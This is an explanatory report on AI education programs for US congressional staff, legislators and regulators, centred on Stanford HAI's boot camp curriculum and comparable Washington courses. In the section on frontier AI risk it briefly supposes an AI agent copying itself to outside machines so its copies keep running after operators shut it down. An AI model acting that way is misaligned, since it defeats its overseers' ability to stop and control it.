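# AI education programs for serving legislators, their staff and regulators

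## What are these programs, and what gap are they meant to fill?

AI education programs for public officials are courses, briefings and demonstrations for serving legislators, their staff, civil servants and regulators. Universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and governments run them in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They range from half an hour in one legislator's office to several days on a university campus. Organisers usually justify them by pointing out that legislatures must write rules for a technology that few of their members or staff have studied.

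No US House member's office can hire a specialist for every subject, because the House allows each member at most 18 permanent employees. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, put the average office at about 15 people, roughly eight of them in Washington and the rest in the home district. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, described the result in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Congressional staff come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction.

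The bills that congressional offices have to assess can be long and technical. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 270 pages on the most capable AI models. The draft would also override certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), so an office has to weigh its own state's rules against a national scheme that it may only partly understand.

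State legislators face even more bills. Transformer reported 1,346 AI bills in 48 states in 2026, while Mondaq put the number above 1,500, because not all trackers define "AI" the same way. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills in 2025 and 634 in 2024. Only 144 of the 2025 bills became law, about one in eight. Much of a legislative office's work is therefore taking positions on bills that will fail, without knowing in advance which ones those are.

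### Who decides what

Legislators vote, sponsor bills and question witnesses, so they need a sense of what is at stake and some way of telling which experts to believe. They may have little time for either. MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action* reports an offhand guess at a conference by Don Beyer, a House member studying for a master's degree in computer science, that perhaps 25 of his some 430 colleagues follow AI policy seriously. He attributed the low number to their lack of technical background.

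Personal staff advise the member on how to vote and which bills to sign on to. One person often covers several unrelated subjects, so they mainly need to be able to read a bill summary critically and know whom to call. Committee staff draft and negotiate the text and arrange witnesses, so they need more detailed knowledge, such as which companies a given definition of "model" would cover.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that civil servants in parliamentary systems play a larger part in developing policy, whereas the American system leaves Congress to write the laws. After a law passes, regulators decide what it requires of a particular company and whether that company has complied, which can mean examining technical evidence that the company itself produced. Half a day on how chatbots work might be useful to a legislator but do little to prepare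 a regulator for that work.

### How much expertise Congress has lost

Beth Noveck, chief AI strategist for the state of New Jersey, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that the number of committee staff had fallen by roughly 40 percent since 1980 and that Congress's in-house expertise had shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s (*Written Testimony of Dr. Beth Simone Noveck*). By in-house expertise she meant three support agencies: the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

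Both figures need qualifying. The first holds for the House, where Petersen counted 1,991 committee staff in 1980 and 1,170 in 2023. Most of that fall came between 1994 and 1995, when the number dropped from 1,947 to 1,258. In the Senate, committee staff grew slightly, from 1,084 in 1977 to 1,194 in 2022, according to Saksa in the newspaper Roll Call.

The 45 percent figure is less reliable. It also appears in the Brookings Institution's *Vital Stats*, where it covers 1975 to 2015 and so leaves out the past decade. The same article says GAO's staff fell 39 percent, from 4,905 in 1975 to 2,989 in 2015, while numbers at the other two agencies were relatively unchanged. If so, the three agencies together lost less than 39 percent of their staff, and most of those lost were auditors. GAO has since built up a science and technology team of more than 100 people, though Kosar does not regard it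 as a full replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory body that Congress abolished in the 1990s.

Petersen found that the House had 4.7 percent more staff in 2023 than in 1977, with growth in leadership offices and central administration. But the number of staff whose job is to know one area well, whom Saksa called the subject matter experts of Congress, declined.

The Supreme Court has made that kind of knowledge more valuable. Its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended judges' practice of deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Rackey (2026) argued in *Written Testimony of John D. Rackey, Ph.D* that Congress now has to be "much more active and detailed in its policymaking" and lacks the expertise and staff for it. Rackey works on congressional reform at the Bipartisan Policy Center and was asking for more committee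 funding at an appropriations hearing. But staff had complained of something similar well before the current wave of AI bills. In a 2016 survey that the Brennan Center cites, 81 percent of senior staffers called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had.

A course does not bring any of those people back. It takes several hours or days from staff who are already short of time, and offers them a better idea of what they are reading. Staffing figures show that a gap exists, but not whether training can fill it.

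### The formats

A boot camp is a residential course of a few days for a small, selected group. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs one every year for congressional staffers. Being away from their desks gives participants time to ask basic questions and meet colleagues from other offices, but only people whose employers can spare them can attend.

Briefings last from half an hour to half a day and can be for one office or an open audience. A briefing series consists of several briefings, and people may attend only some of them. In a multi-week course, the same group meets repeatedly, often with reading or exercises in between, so teachers can build on earlier sessions and find out what participants remember.

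The word "fellowship" is used for different kinds of programs. FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains groups of mid-career staff who already work in Congress or the administration. In a placement fellowship, a program selects someone with relevant expertise and pays for or arranges a limited term inside a government office.

Mass online training reaches far more people at a far lower cost per person. In one year, InnovateUS, the nonprofit that Noveck founded, trained more than 125,000 public servants in AI, innovation and public engagement skills. But such online lessons cannot easily cover one committee's bill in detail.

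In a live demonstration, an instructor runs an AI system in front of the audience. For example, staffers might watch an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, try to break into a practice website. Watching this can be more persuasive than seeing a slide. But the instructor chose the task, and one successful run is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed elsewhere.

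### Two aims that share a name

"AI literacy" can mean knowing enough to use AI sensibly, or enough to judge claims about it. A staffer with the first kind can get a decent summary from a chatbot and knows to check it. The second kind is closer to the purpose Transformer described for the programs around Congress: knowing which questions to ask, which answers to distrust, and when a neutral-sounding claim reflects a political position. These skills matter even more where company-sponsored briefings are the most readily available alternative to such programs.

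Most of what the House now teaches is the first kind. Noveck told the subcommittee in December 2025 that Congress had no institution-wide AI training, but that is no longer a fair description of the House. Microsoft began providing training there in February 2026, according to Wilson's *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) records that by the end of June the House had given all its staff a secure chatbot, developed separate AI courses for legislative, communications, district and administrative staff, and started a class named "AI and Legislative Writing". None of this training covers how to regulate AI, but it answers a real need. Wilson, who trains congressional staff for the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, wrote in March that staff still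 "feel behind, unsure of what is permitted".

People disagree about whether the first kind of literacy leads to the second. Adam Kovacevich, head of the tech-industry policy group Chamber of Progress, complained in NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) that lawmakers are writing rules for technology many of them have never used. A senior Democrat had remarked that nobody needs to take heroin to know it should be regulated. Kovacevich replied that heroin has no upside to preserve, and that a bill will probably be "all brakes and no steering wheel" if the legislator writing it knows only the harms of AI.

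The Congressional Research Service tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Fewer than 3 percent of the summaries met its standards, its director told lawmakers at a House hearing covered in FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. The lawmakers were "stunned". People who regularly use AI and check its output might have been less surprised, and their experience of its everyday reliability would help them judge a bill on, for example, automated benefit decisions.

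Using chatbots would help much less with understanding the gravest risks. Summarising letters with a chatbot every day doesn't teach someone whether the same model could help an attacker break into a power company, because finding that out takes specialist testing. NPR reported in September 2026 that Senate staff had only three basic chatbots and no authorised agent tools, even though agents are at the center of the current debate.

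### Frontier AI and frontier AI risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may not be one now. The term is also now used in law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the most advanced AI models, and it takes several forms. One is help with weapons, such as a model coaching someone with little laboratory training through the steps of growing a dangerous virus. Another is cyberattack, such as a model finding an unknown flaw in a hospital network and writing the code to shut the network down. A third is loss of human control. For example, an AI agent given a long task on a company's servers might copy itself to outside machines so that it can finish, and the copies would keep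 running after its operators switched off the original.

These examples illustrate a subject that a course on "AI" can easily miss, though experts disagree about how likely each one is. The state laws that Mondaq surveyed also cover companion chatbots, mental health applications and automated decisions about individuals. A staffer could take a sound course on all of those and still have no view on whether a frontier model needs testing before release.

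### From attendance to action

Dana, an imaginary staffer, handles health, farming and technology for a House member. A university offers her office a place at a three-day boot camp on frontier AI. Several things must then happen, one after another, for that place to affect a law.

The right person must attend, but Dana may sign up and then miss the week because of a vote on farm subsidies. Staff often miss courses they sign up for. The House's own Staff Academy, which teaches all subjects, had 11,428 registrations but only 5,846 attendances in the first half of 2026, according to the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer. Her office might send an intern instead. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* reports that interns and other temporary staff make up about 19 percent of workforce capacity in the House, and that only 13 percent of interns since 2009 have stayed or come back.

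If Dana does go, she has to learn something, remember it, and still be in her job when a bill arrives eight months later. Rackey described turnover in the legislative branch as near an all-time high, and a trained staffer who leaves for a lobbying firm takes her knowledge with her. If Dana stays and sees a flaw in the bill, she may lack the authority to fix it, because her boss may not sit on the committee that is amending it or the chief of staff may already have promised support. Finally, she has to act by writing the memo or proposing the amendment.

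An invitation to one of these programs leads to action only if the invitee attends, learns the material, remembers it, has the authority to use it, and acts on it. If each step had a 70 percent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, about 17 percent of invitations (0.7⁵) would lead to action. The 70 percent figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a well-taught course can have little effect on legislation.

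Researchers who study workplace training use a standard four-level scale to describe how far the evidence for a program goes. Donald Kirkpatrick, an American professor, proposed it in 1959.

| Level | What it measures | What it would look like for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Whether participants liked the training | She gives the boot camp five out of five on the exit form |
| 2. Learning | Whether they know or can do more | She scores higher than before on a test about how companies check models for dangerous abilities |
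| 3. Behavior | Whether they act differently at work | She asks a bill's sponsors who would verify those checks, a question she would not have asked before |
| 4. Results | Whether outcomes differ | The sponsors add an independent check, and it catches a problem |

A count of participants measures only attendance, which falls short of even the first level. A high score on one level also doesn't guarantee a high score on the next. Dana could enjoy the three days and remember very little, or learn a great deal and never see a bill on the subject. She could also act differently but wrongly if the speakers gave her a one-sided account.

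The upper levels are also hard to measure because of selection effects, which are differences caused by who chose or was chosen to attend rather than by the teaching. Dana may have said yes to the boot camp because she already worried about frontier AI, in which case she might have asked her sharp question anyway. The usual remedy is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the training. For example, an organiser with 60 applicants and 30 places would draw lots and later compare the two groups.

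## What do staffers learn at Stanford's congressional boot camp?

Every August, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) brings roughly 25 to 30 congressional staffers to campus for three days of talks, lab visits and dinners. The 2026 timetable had 15 classroom sessions totaling 15.5 hours. Five of them covered uses of AI in particular settings, such as hospitals and schools. None had frontier AI risk as its main subject, although the sessions on governance and on AI agents came close.

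### From cybersecurity to AI

Amy Zegart, Herb Lin and Russell Wald founded Stanford's first boot camp for Congress in 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the booklet for that year's participants. The first camp was about cybersecurity. Wald, who now runs HAI, recalled in VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI* that someone on the Intelligence Committee had suggested the camp would do the nation a service if it moved staff "from a three to a five" on a ten-point scale of general knowledge.

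AI entered the program gradually, which probably explains why accounts disagree about when the AI boot camp began. The 2022 booklet has a photograph of the 2019 group at a "Boot Camp on Cyber & AI" run by the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford. The headline of Stanford HAI's *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford* uses a similar name, "Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Boot Camp". In 2023, HAI dated the launch to 2019. But Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) called the 2022 event the first Stanford congressional boot camp focused solely on AI, and LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, also counts from 2022. So 2019 is a reasonable date for the first camp that included AI, and 2022 for the first devoted entirely to it. HAI now uses the later date, describing the 2026 camp as part of the program's fifth year.

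The earlier date also fits the total of 76 participants since the launch that Stanford HAI (2023) reported. That is the sum of 24 people in 2019, 24 in 2022 and 28 in 2023, with no camps in the pandemic summers of 2020 and 2021.

### Who attends

The headcounts differ slightly depending on who did the counting.

| Year | HAI's articles | Biographies in HAI's booklet | LegiStorm | Party split (LegiStorm) |
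|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25 | 26 | 24 | 13 Democrats, 11 Republicans |
| 2023 | 28 | – | 32 | 15 Democrats, 16 Republicans |
| 2024 | – | – | 27 | 13 Democrats, 13 Republicans |
| 2026 | – | 24 | – | – |

LegiStorm took its numbers from participation lists in the travel disclosures that staffers file with the House and Senate. Its party figures for 2023 and 2024 each leave one person unassigned. Late cancellations could explain why the 2022 booklet has more names than either other count, but they can't easily explain why LegiStorm found four more people than HAI did in 2023. Washington Examiner's *Dozens of congressional staffers descend on Stanford for AI boot camp* supports HAI's figure for that year, though its number also came from Wald. On any of these counts, the camp is about the size of a school class and split almost evenly between the parties.

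Staffers have to apply. HAI wants mid- to senior-level people in permanent jobs and does not accept congressional fellows, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026). Participants get free flights from Washington, a free hotel and meals, and a Stanford certificate. Wald told VentureBeat that applications rose 40 percent in 2023, when HAI raised the number of places from 24 to 28. He did not give the number of applicants, so it is hard to tell how selective the camp is, but if there are more applicants than places, HAI could assign the places by lottery.

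HAI tries to balance the group by race, gender, party and chamber, and to include people from different parts of Congress. "You don't want everyone coming from the Senate Intelligence Committee, right?" Wald said. HAI deliberately makes them travel to California because, he explained, a sick child or some other interruption would keep people away in Washington, whereas someone who has boarded a plane is committed. Attendance at the House's own courses supports his point, since only about half of registrations lead to attendance.

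The 2026 camp had about as many staffers as the 2022 camp, but more of them worked for individual members and fewer for committees. The 2022 booklet has biographies of 26 people, with 13 from members' offices, 12 from committees and one from a caucus. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the booklet for the latest camp, lists 24 people, of whom 19 work for individual members, three for committees and two for Republican policy groups. Those 19 are nine legislative assistants, six policy advisers or counsel, three legislative directors and a deputy chief of staff.

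The 2026 group had only three committee aides, and so far fewer people who would write the text of an AI law. Two of the three work on appropriations, and the third works for the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. None came from the House or Senate committees that deal with commerce and science, though an aide to Representative Bob Latta had previously been an AI policy fellow at the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which slightly reduces the difference. It is unclear from the biographies whether HAI now prefers members' offices or whether fewer committee staff applied.

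Only 11 of the 24 biographies mention AI as part of the person's current work. The rest include a health aide, an energy adviser and a national security adviser. HAI says it wants this audience, but a course for specialists would be hard to teach to such a group. One participant, policy counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, described himself as especially interested in AI alignment and control, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human authority, and he would presumably keep that interest whatever the speakers said.

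### Three days in August 2026

The camp ran from August 10 to 12. HAI's director, James Landay, opened it with a session on "human-centered" AI, the idea that developers should consider users, communities and society from the start and work with designers, social scientists and doctors. A session on data then covered how developers collect and clean the material that AI systems learn from, how biases get into it, and how privacy and ownership rules limit what developers can build. The next hour, on computer chips, covered how computing power affects what a model can do, how much energy it takes, and why countries compete for it.

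The first afternoon ended with the sessions "Mitigating Risk: Implementing Safe and Robust AI" and "The Governance of AI". At dinner, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson spoke about automation and work.

Tuesday was mostly about applications. The healthcare session covered faster diagnosis and new treatments, but also weak evaluation of medical devices and uncertainty over who is liable when something goes wrong. Staffers then visited Stanford's robotics center and discussed what robots and autonomous vehicles might mean for policy. An hour-long session on education dealt with AI tutoring and the privacy of children's data. Daniel Ho, a law professor who has built AI tools with federal agencies, covered the government's own use of AI.

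The last session of the day covered business and had two speakers from venture capital firms and one from Google DeepMind. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then joined Fei-Fei Li, HAI's founding director, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice for a dinner discussion about American leadership in AI.

Wednesday began with a tour of SLAC, a national laboratory at Stanford, and a session on AI in scientific research. The remaining sessions covered AI's electricity needs, national security, laws that Congress wrote before the internet existed, and AI agents. Of these, only the national security session lasted longer than an hour. A final evening conversation was about where the technology might go next.

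The table below puts each session in one category, based on the main subject of its booklet description, and counts its full scheduled length. It excludes lab visits, meals, morning reviews and evening events.

| Main subject | Sessions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI: healthcare, robotics, education, government, science | 5 | 5 |
| What AI runs on: data, chips, energy | 3 | 3 |
| Governance, law and business | 3 | 3 |
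| Design and reliability: human-centered AI, "Mitigating Risk" | 2 | 2 |
| National security | 1 | 1.5 |
| AI agents | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **15.5** |

Uses of AI took up about a third of the time. The categories are rough, since the healthcare session, for instance, also covered liability law. But moving an hour between categories would still leave none for frontier AI risk.

### How much time goes to frontier AI risk?

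HAI describes the "Mitigating Risk" session as being about "safety-critical systems such as driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft", and lists biased inputs, changing conditions and decisions that nobody can explain as the difficulties. The speakers' work fits that description. Mykel Kochenderfer's early research led to a system for preventing collisions between aircraft, and Sanmi Koyejo studies trustworthy machine learning with a focus on neuroscience and healthcare.

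Some of this carries over to frontier AI, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable in either case. But a collision-avoidance system performs one task, so engineers can define failure and test for it. A frontier model will attempt a huge range of tasks, including some its developer never considered, and it may be dangerous precisely because it works well for someone planning an attack. A staffer who fully understood the aircraft case would still need to learn how people test whether a model could help an attacker.

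The governance session came closer. Its description covers government institutes that evaluate AI and laws that put "guardrails around model development", both directly relevant to frontier models. One speaker, Rob Reich, had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024–25. Another, Rishi Bommasani, studies the large general-purpose models on which many AI products depend. At least one of them very likely brought up dangerous capabilities. But they shared an hour with a third speaker, Deborah Raji, who works on accountability for many kinds of automated systems, and the stated topic was the ethical and responsible deployment of AI in general.

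HAI introduced the session on agents by citing everyday errands such as booking travel and ordering prescription refills, then listed job disruption, security vulnerabilities and "delegation of control" as concerns. Delegating control means letting software act for you, for example with your credit card. This can also lead to loss of control, a much more serious problem. The moderator, Andy Zhang, had led development of Cybench, a test of AI agents' cybersecurity abilities and the risks they pose, so he was well placed to steer the discussion towards cyberattacks.

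The national security session was the longest, but its description is mainly about espionage. It covers how American intelligence agencies work and why AI forces them to adapt. The panel, which included former Pentagon policy chief Colin Kahl, could have discussed AI-assisted weapons, but the description didn't require it. The session on electricity, "Powering AI: Meeting the Energy Demands Needed for Frontier AI", was the only one with "frontier AI" in its title.

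No session had frontier AI risk as its main subject. Counting the sessions on governance and agents in full gives two hours on the topic, or 13 percent of class time. Adding the sessions on national security and "Mitigating Risk" gives 4.5 hours, but that total would be right only if the speakers largely ignored their assigned topics. The boot camp probably spent some time on frontier AI risk, but less than two hours.

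The booklet may also be a poor guide to what speakers said. HAI printed it before the event, and parts of it seem to come from the year before. The heading above the first day's session descriptions reads "Monday, August 11, 2026", but August 11 fell on a Monday in 2025, not 2026. Speakers who have given a talk several times may well have updated it since its description was written. HAI has put recordings of two 2025 sessions and a 2023 keynote online, but their titles concern business leadership, open innovation and democracy.

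The 2022 talks are better documented because HAI's article on that camp summarised five sessions. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's center for research on foundation models, told staffers that competition was making AI companies more secretive. He said that the most capable models were privately held and that independent researchers needed to be able to study them. This is relevant to anyone writing rules for frontier AI, though in HAI's summary Liang presented it as a problem of openness rather than of severe harm.

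The article covers four other talks. Brynjolfsson estimated that each dollar spent on technology requires another nine or ten for reorganising companies and training workers. Jennifer King suggested taxing data as an asset. Dan Schwartz described six uses of AI in classrooms, and Ho explained how US Customs and Border Protection abandoned an iris scanner after the contractor refused to explain its flaws. A staffer could use Ho's example almost immediately by asking whether a bill on government purchasing lets agencies demand such explanations.

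### What has changed since 2022?

Counted the same way, the 2022 camp also had 15 sessions, lasting 15 hours in total. Seven subjects appear in both years: safety in vehicles and aircraft, data, healthcare, education, government use, business and national security. The description of "Mitigating Risk" is almost identical in both years, although AI changed a great deal in the four years between them.

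In 2022 HAI also taught staffers about disinformation and deepfakes, competition with China, climate, the arts, and digital addiction. By 2026 none of these had its own session, and the future of work had moved to a dinner talk. HAI had added sessions on human-centered design, chips, governance, robotics, science, energy, old laws, and AI agents.

It also dropped two introductory sessions. One explained basic concepts such as neural networks and gradient descent, the procedure that gradually adjusts a model to reduce its errors. The other covered how developers create foundation models, what the models require and what unexpected consequences they have. Today's frontier models are built in broadly the same way, so the 2022 group may have got a better grounding in how they work than the 2026 group did. But the 2026 group had the hours on governance and agents, and its members had probably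 used chatbots for years. On frontier AI, the curriculum shifted from how the models work towards how to govern them, without adding a session on the worst harms they might cause.

The 2026 agenda has no crisis simulation either. In 2023 participants spent three hours role-playing the National Security Council, and Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* (2023) describes the scenario as a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Stanford HAI (2025) advertised a three-hour simulation for that year's camp too. Unlike a panel, a simulation makes staffers take decisions with incomplete information, and it would also let an instructor see how well they apply what they have heard.

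### Should the course be this broad?

HAI argues that AI is "not solely a technical matter" and that policy analysts easily get lost in technical details. Its page for the 2025 camp lists economics, law, medicine, political science and psychology among the fields needed to understand the effects of AI. Wald told VentureBeat that AI had spread beyond the science and technology committees, so people who work on health or labor would have to deal with it even if they weren't technologists. He thought having them build a model on their laptops would be counterproductive. In his view, they needed to know what the technology can and cannot do and be able to think critically about it, rather than be told which policies to support.

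This is a good argument when applied to the group HAI actually teaches. The health aide will probably face a question about diagnostic software before one about a rogue AI agent. A broad program may also attract people who would never sign up for three days on catastrophic risk. Experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are, so a speaker with strong views could leave staffers with a one-sided impression they had no time to check.

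But Congress is now considering rules for frontier models, including the Great American AI Act. A staffer whose boss has to vote on such a bill needs to know who tests a model for dangerous abilities, what the tests can miss, and what happens if a model fails. Hospitals and teachers can tell a congressional office how AI affects them, but far fewer people can explain those tests, and many of those people work for the companies that the bill would regulate. An independent university could therefore be especially useful. The subject would not be out of place in Congress. According to VentureBeat, the topics for the forums that Senate leader Chuck Schumer was planning in 2023 included high-risk models and existential risks.

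None of the 15 sessions is devoted to severe risks from frontier models. Breadth is a reason to keep healthcare and schools on the agenda, but it doesn't explain this omission. HAI could make room without cutting a subject by keeping half of "Mitigating Risk" for vehicles and aircraft and spending the other half on how to read a frontier developer's safety tests, preferably with two speakers who disagree about what the results mean. That would suit Wald's aim of teaching people to think critically without telling them what to conclude.

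### What participants say they gained

Agbeko Petty, counsel to the House Judiciary Committee, attended in 2023. He said he left with "a more nuanced understanding of AI's potential and risks" and of the importance of governance, and that every congressional staffer should go. HAI published his comments in its own article about the camp, which was unlikely to feature a disappointed participant. His comments are good evidence that he liked the camp, the first of Kirkpatrick's levels, but weaker evidence that he learned from it, because people often misjudge how much they have learned and he did not name anything that he now understood differently.

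At the 2026 camp, HAI staff set aside 15 minutes on Tuesday and half an hour on Wednesday to go over key concepts and answer questions. In 2022, they asked participants at the closing dinner what they had enjoyed and what to improve. Neither agenda includes a test, and participants receive the certificate for completing the program.

Wald has pointed out that one participant from 2019 went on to join President Biden's cabinet, and that others took leadership positions at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office. VentureBeat took the cabinet member to be Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative. People who rise that far were probably already doing well when Stanford picked them, and a trade representative is not appointed because of a few days of lectures on cybersecurity and AI.

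The attendance lists show that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who released the Great American AI Act, both sent staff to the 2022 camp. But their offices would very likely have worked on AI without Stanford's help. Obernolte already had a master's degree in AI, and Trahan's adviser had led work on AI ethics at IBM's federal consulting division before coming to work in Congress.

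## How do other briefings and courses for lawmakers and staff work?

Staffers who can't spend three days in California can take an AI course in Washington. Universities and think tanks there usually teach in sessions of an hour or two, often on Fridays, when offices are quieter because many members have gone home to their districts. Few members enrol in courses. Members are more likely to meet experts in closed sessions, where the public can't hear their questions.

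### Courses in Washington

In May and June 2024, Princeton University held two "AI Policy Precepts", named after its small discussion classes. It sought about 18 participants from Congress and federal agencies, who had to commit to both afternoons. The first session covered predictive AI, such as systems that forecast who will repay a loan, and the second covered generative AI, which produces text and images. Each session had 40 minutes of introductions and talks, 80 minutes of discussion and 20 minutes of reflection, followed by drinks. Participants received case studies in advance on subjects such as healthcare, employment and credit. Arguing about a case soon reveals misunderstandings that a lecturer might never notice.

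Princeton has held four rounds of precepts, according to the university's *The Princeton AI Dialogues*. It also briefs House and Senate staff. The December 2025 briefings were about AI companions and mental health, and those planned for April 2026 were about jobs, so neither set was about frontier AI risk.

Johns Hopkins University experts met with about 50 congressional staffers in Washington in July 2024 to discuss AI in government, national security and ethics, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024).

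The Wilson Center's Tech Labs, the program with the most alumni, nearly disappeared in 2025. The center, a think tank that Congress established in 1968, had run the labs for government staff since 2016. Each lab met for two hours on six Fridays and included practical exercises and debates. The center says more than 1,200 staffers from Congress and federal agencies had taken part by early 2025. On March 14, President Trump ordered the center to cut its work to the minimum required by law. In April, the Wilson Center (2025) announced that it would not continue with planned programming. An advanced AI lab scheduled to start on March 21 would have been about halfway through. By September, Bravender (2025) was calling the center "a shell of its former self" in *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze*.

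The labs survived because the Meridian International Center, also in Washington, took them on. Meridian celebrated their launch there in October 2025, according to its *Tech Labs Reception*. It now claims 1,500 alumni since 2016, which must include those from the labs' time at the Wilson Center. That is about 150 people a year, split between Congress and the executive branch and between AI and cybersecurity training. By comparison, House members alone employ about 3,500 people in Washington, roughly eight per office.

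The advanced lab spends much more time on frontier AI than Stanford's boot camp does. The Wilson Center's 2025 timetable had separate two-hour sessions on "AI Development and the Frontier", "AI Safety + Security" and cybersecurity. Meridian still covers frontier development and safety, and has participants test AI models, according to Meridian International Center's *The Meridian Tech Labs*. But applicants must have taken the introductory lab or show that they have had other AI training. The introductory lab is mainly about how AI works, its uses in government and national security, and AI development in China. A health aide without other AI training would therefore have to find time for two courses to reach the session on safety.

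Meridian gives a certificate to anyone who attends five of the six sessions. In September 2026 it was taking applications for another advanced lab and for a two-day pilot course on AI and AI safety for diplomats.

Georgetown Law held a two-day course for government staff in August 2025. Kendrea Beers of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at the university, explained how different types of AI call for different kinds of governance, according to Georgetown Law's *2025 Tech Foundations for Government Staff* (2025). Other speakers covered competition law, state AI laws, industry hype and the oversight of autonomous systems. The school also admitted people who had recently left federal jobs. In August 2026 the course page still advertised the 2025 dates, so the course may not have run in 2026.

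### Courses with a point of view

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) designed its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for conservatives and planned for 20 fellows in summer 2026, according to FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*. Fellows meet weekly for eight weeks, mostly over lunch or dinner, and go on a weekend retreat. Each fellow also writes a two-page policy memo, or does a similar project, with help from a mentor. This work makes it easier to judge what fellows have learned than at Stanford's boot camp, which has no test.

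FAI has published the names and jobs of 38 fellows from its previous two groups. Fifteen worked for Congress, seven for other federal bodies and one for Maryland's legislature. Most of the other 15 came from think tanks and companies. Three of the congressional fellows worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, including its general counsel, while Stanford's 2026 group had nobody from that committee. FAI may therefore reach fewer congressional staffers than Stanford but more of those who draft AI laws.

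Its six main topics are an overview of AI, national security, energy, competition with China, the labor market, and "Safety & Family", which covers the effects of AI on children and families, not the control of frontier models. Speakers may well discuss weapons or cyberattacks under national security.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) has since renamed the program the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* and has been recruiting for a winter 2027 group. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. But FAI lists the same six topics as before with "SI" in place of "AI", so the new name is poor evidence that the syllabus has changed.

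For more senior policymakers, FAI co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network, which organises dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, as Transformer reported in June 2026.

Other think tanks differ in how openly they teach their own views. The R Street Institute offers congressional staff six weeks of off-the-record sessions on AI policy "through a market-oriented lens", according to its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) ran a "deep dive" course on AI for congressional and executive staff in early 2024, according to its *Tech Policy 202* (2024). When ITIF offered the series again a year later, it said in *Tech Policy 202* (2025) that the course was not meant to promote its own positions. The Bipartisan Policy Center used money from Google to set up an "AI 101"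 for staffers who don't work directly on AI legislation, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan Policy Center to launch Google-backed ‘AI 101’ for Congress*.

Participants can more easily allow for a bias that the teacher admits. But if they all share it, as is likely in a course for conservatives, they may not hear the best objections until they negotiate with the other party. Stanford's even split between Republicans and Democrats makes that less likely.

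At least three of the programs below were active in 2026.

| Program | Format | Known reach | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Two-afternoon precepts; separate briefings | About 18 places in the 2024 precepts | Briefings scheduled for April |
| Johns Hopkins | Session in July 2024 | About 50 staffers | Unclear |
| Tech Labs (Wilson Center, now Meridian) | Six weekly sessions | 1,500 alumni since 2016 | Active |
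| Georgetown Law, with a CSET teacher | Two days | – | Unclear |
| FAI fellowship | Eight weeks and a retreat | About 20 people per group | Active, under a new name |
| AI Policy Leadership Network | Dinners, expert sessions, trips | – | Active in June |
| R Street fellowship | Six weeks | – | Second group planned |

### Schumer's forums

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised three briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums". He argued that traditional committee hearings were not enough for a technology changing this fast, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. The Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who ran the forums, counted more than 150 experts who took part. The subjects included jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

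The eighth forum, on December 6, 2023, was about "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It had one hour for long-term risks and one for possible solutions (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). Participants included Amanda Ballantyne of the labor federation AFL-CIO, the venture capitalist Martin Casado, and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe (Axios, 2023, *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week*). Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at ITIF, also submitted a statement.

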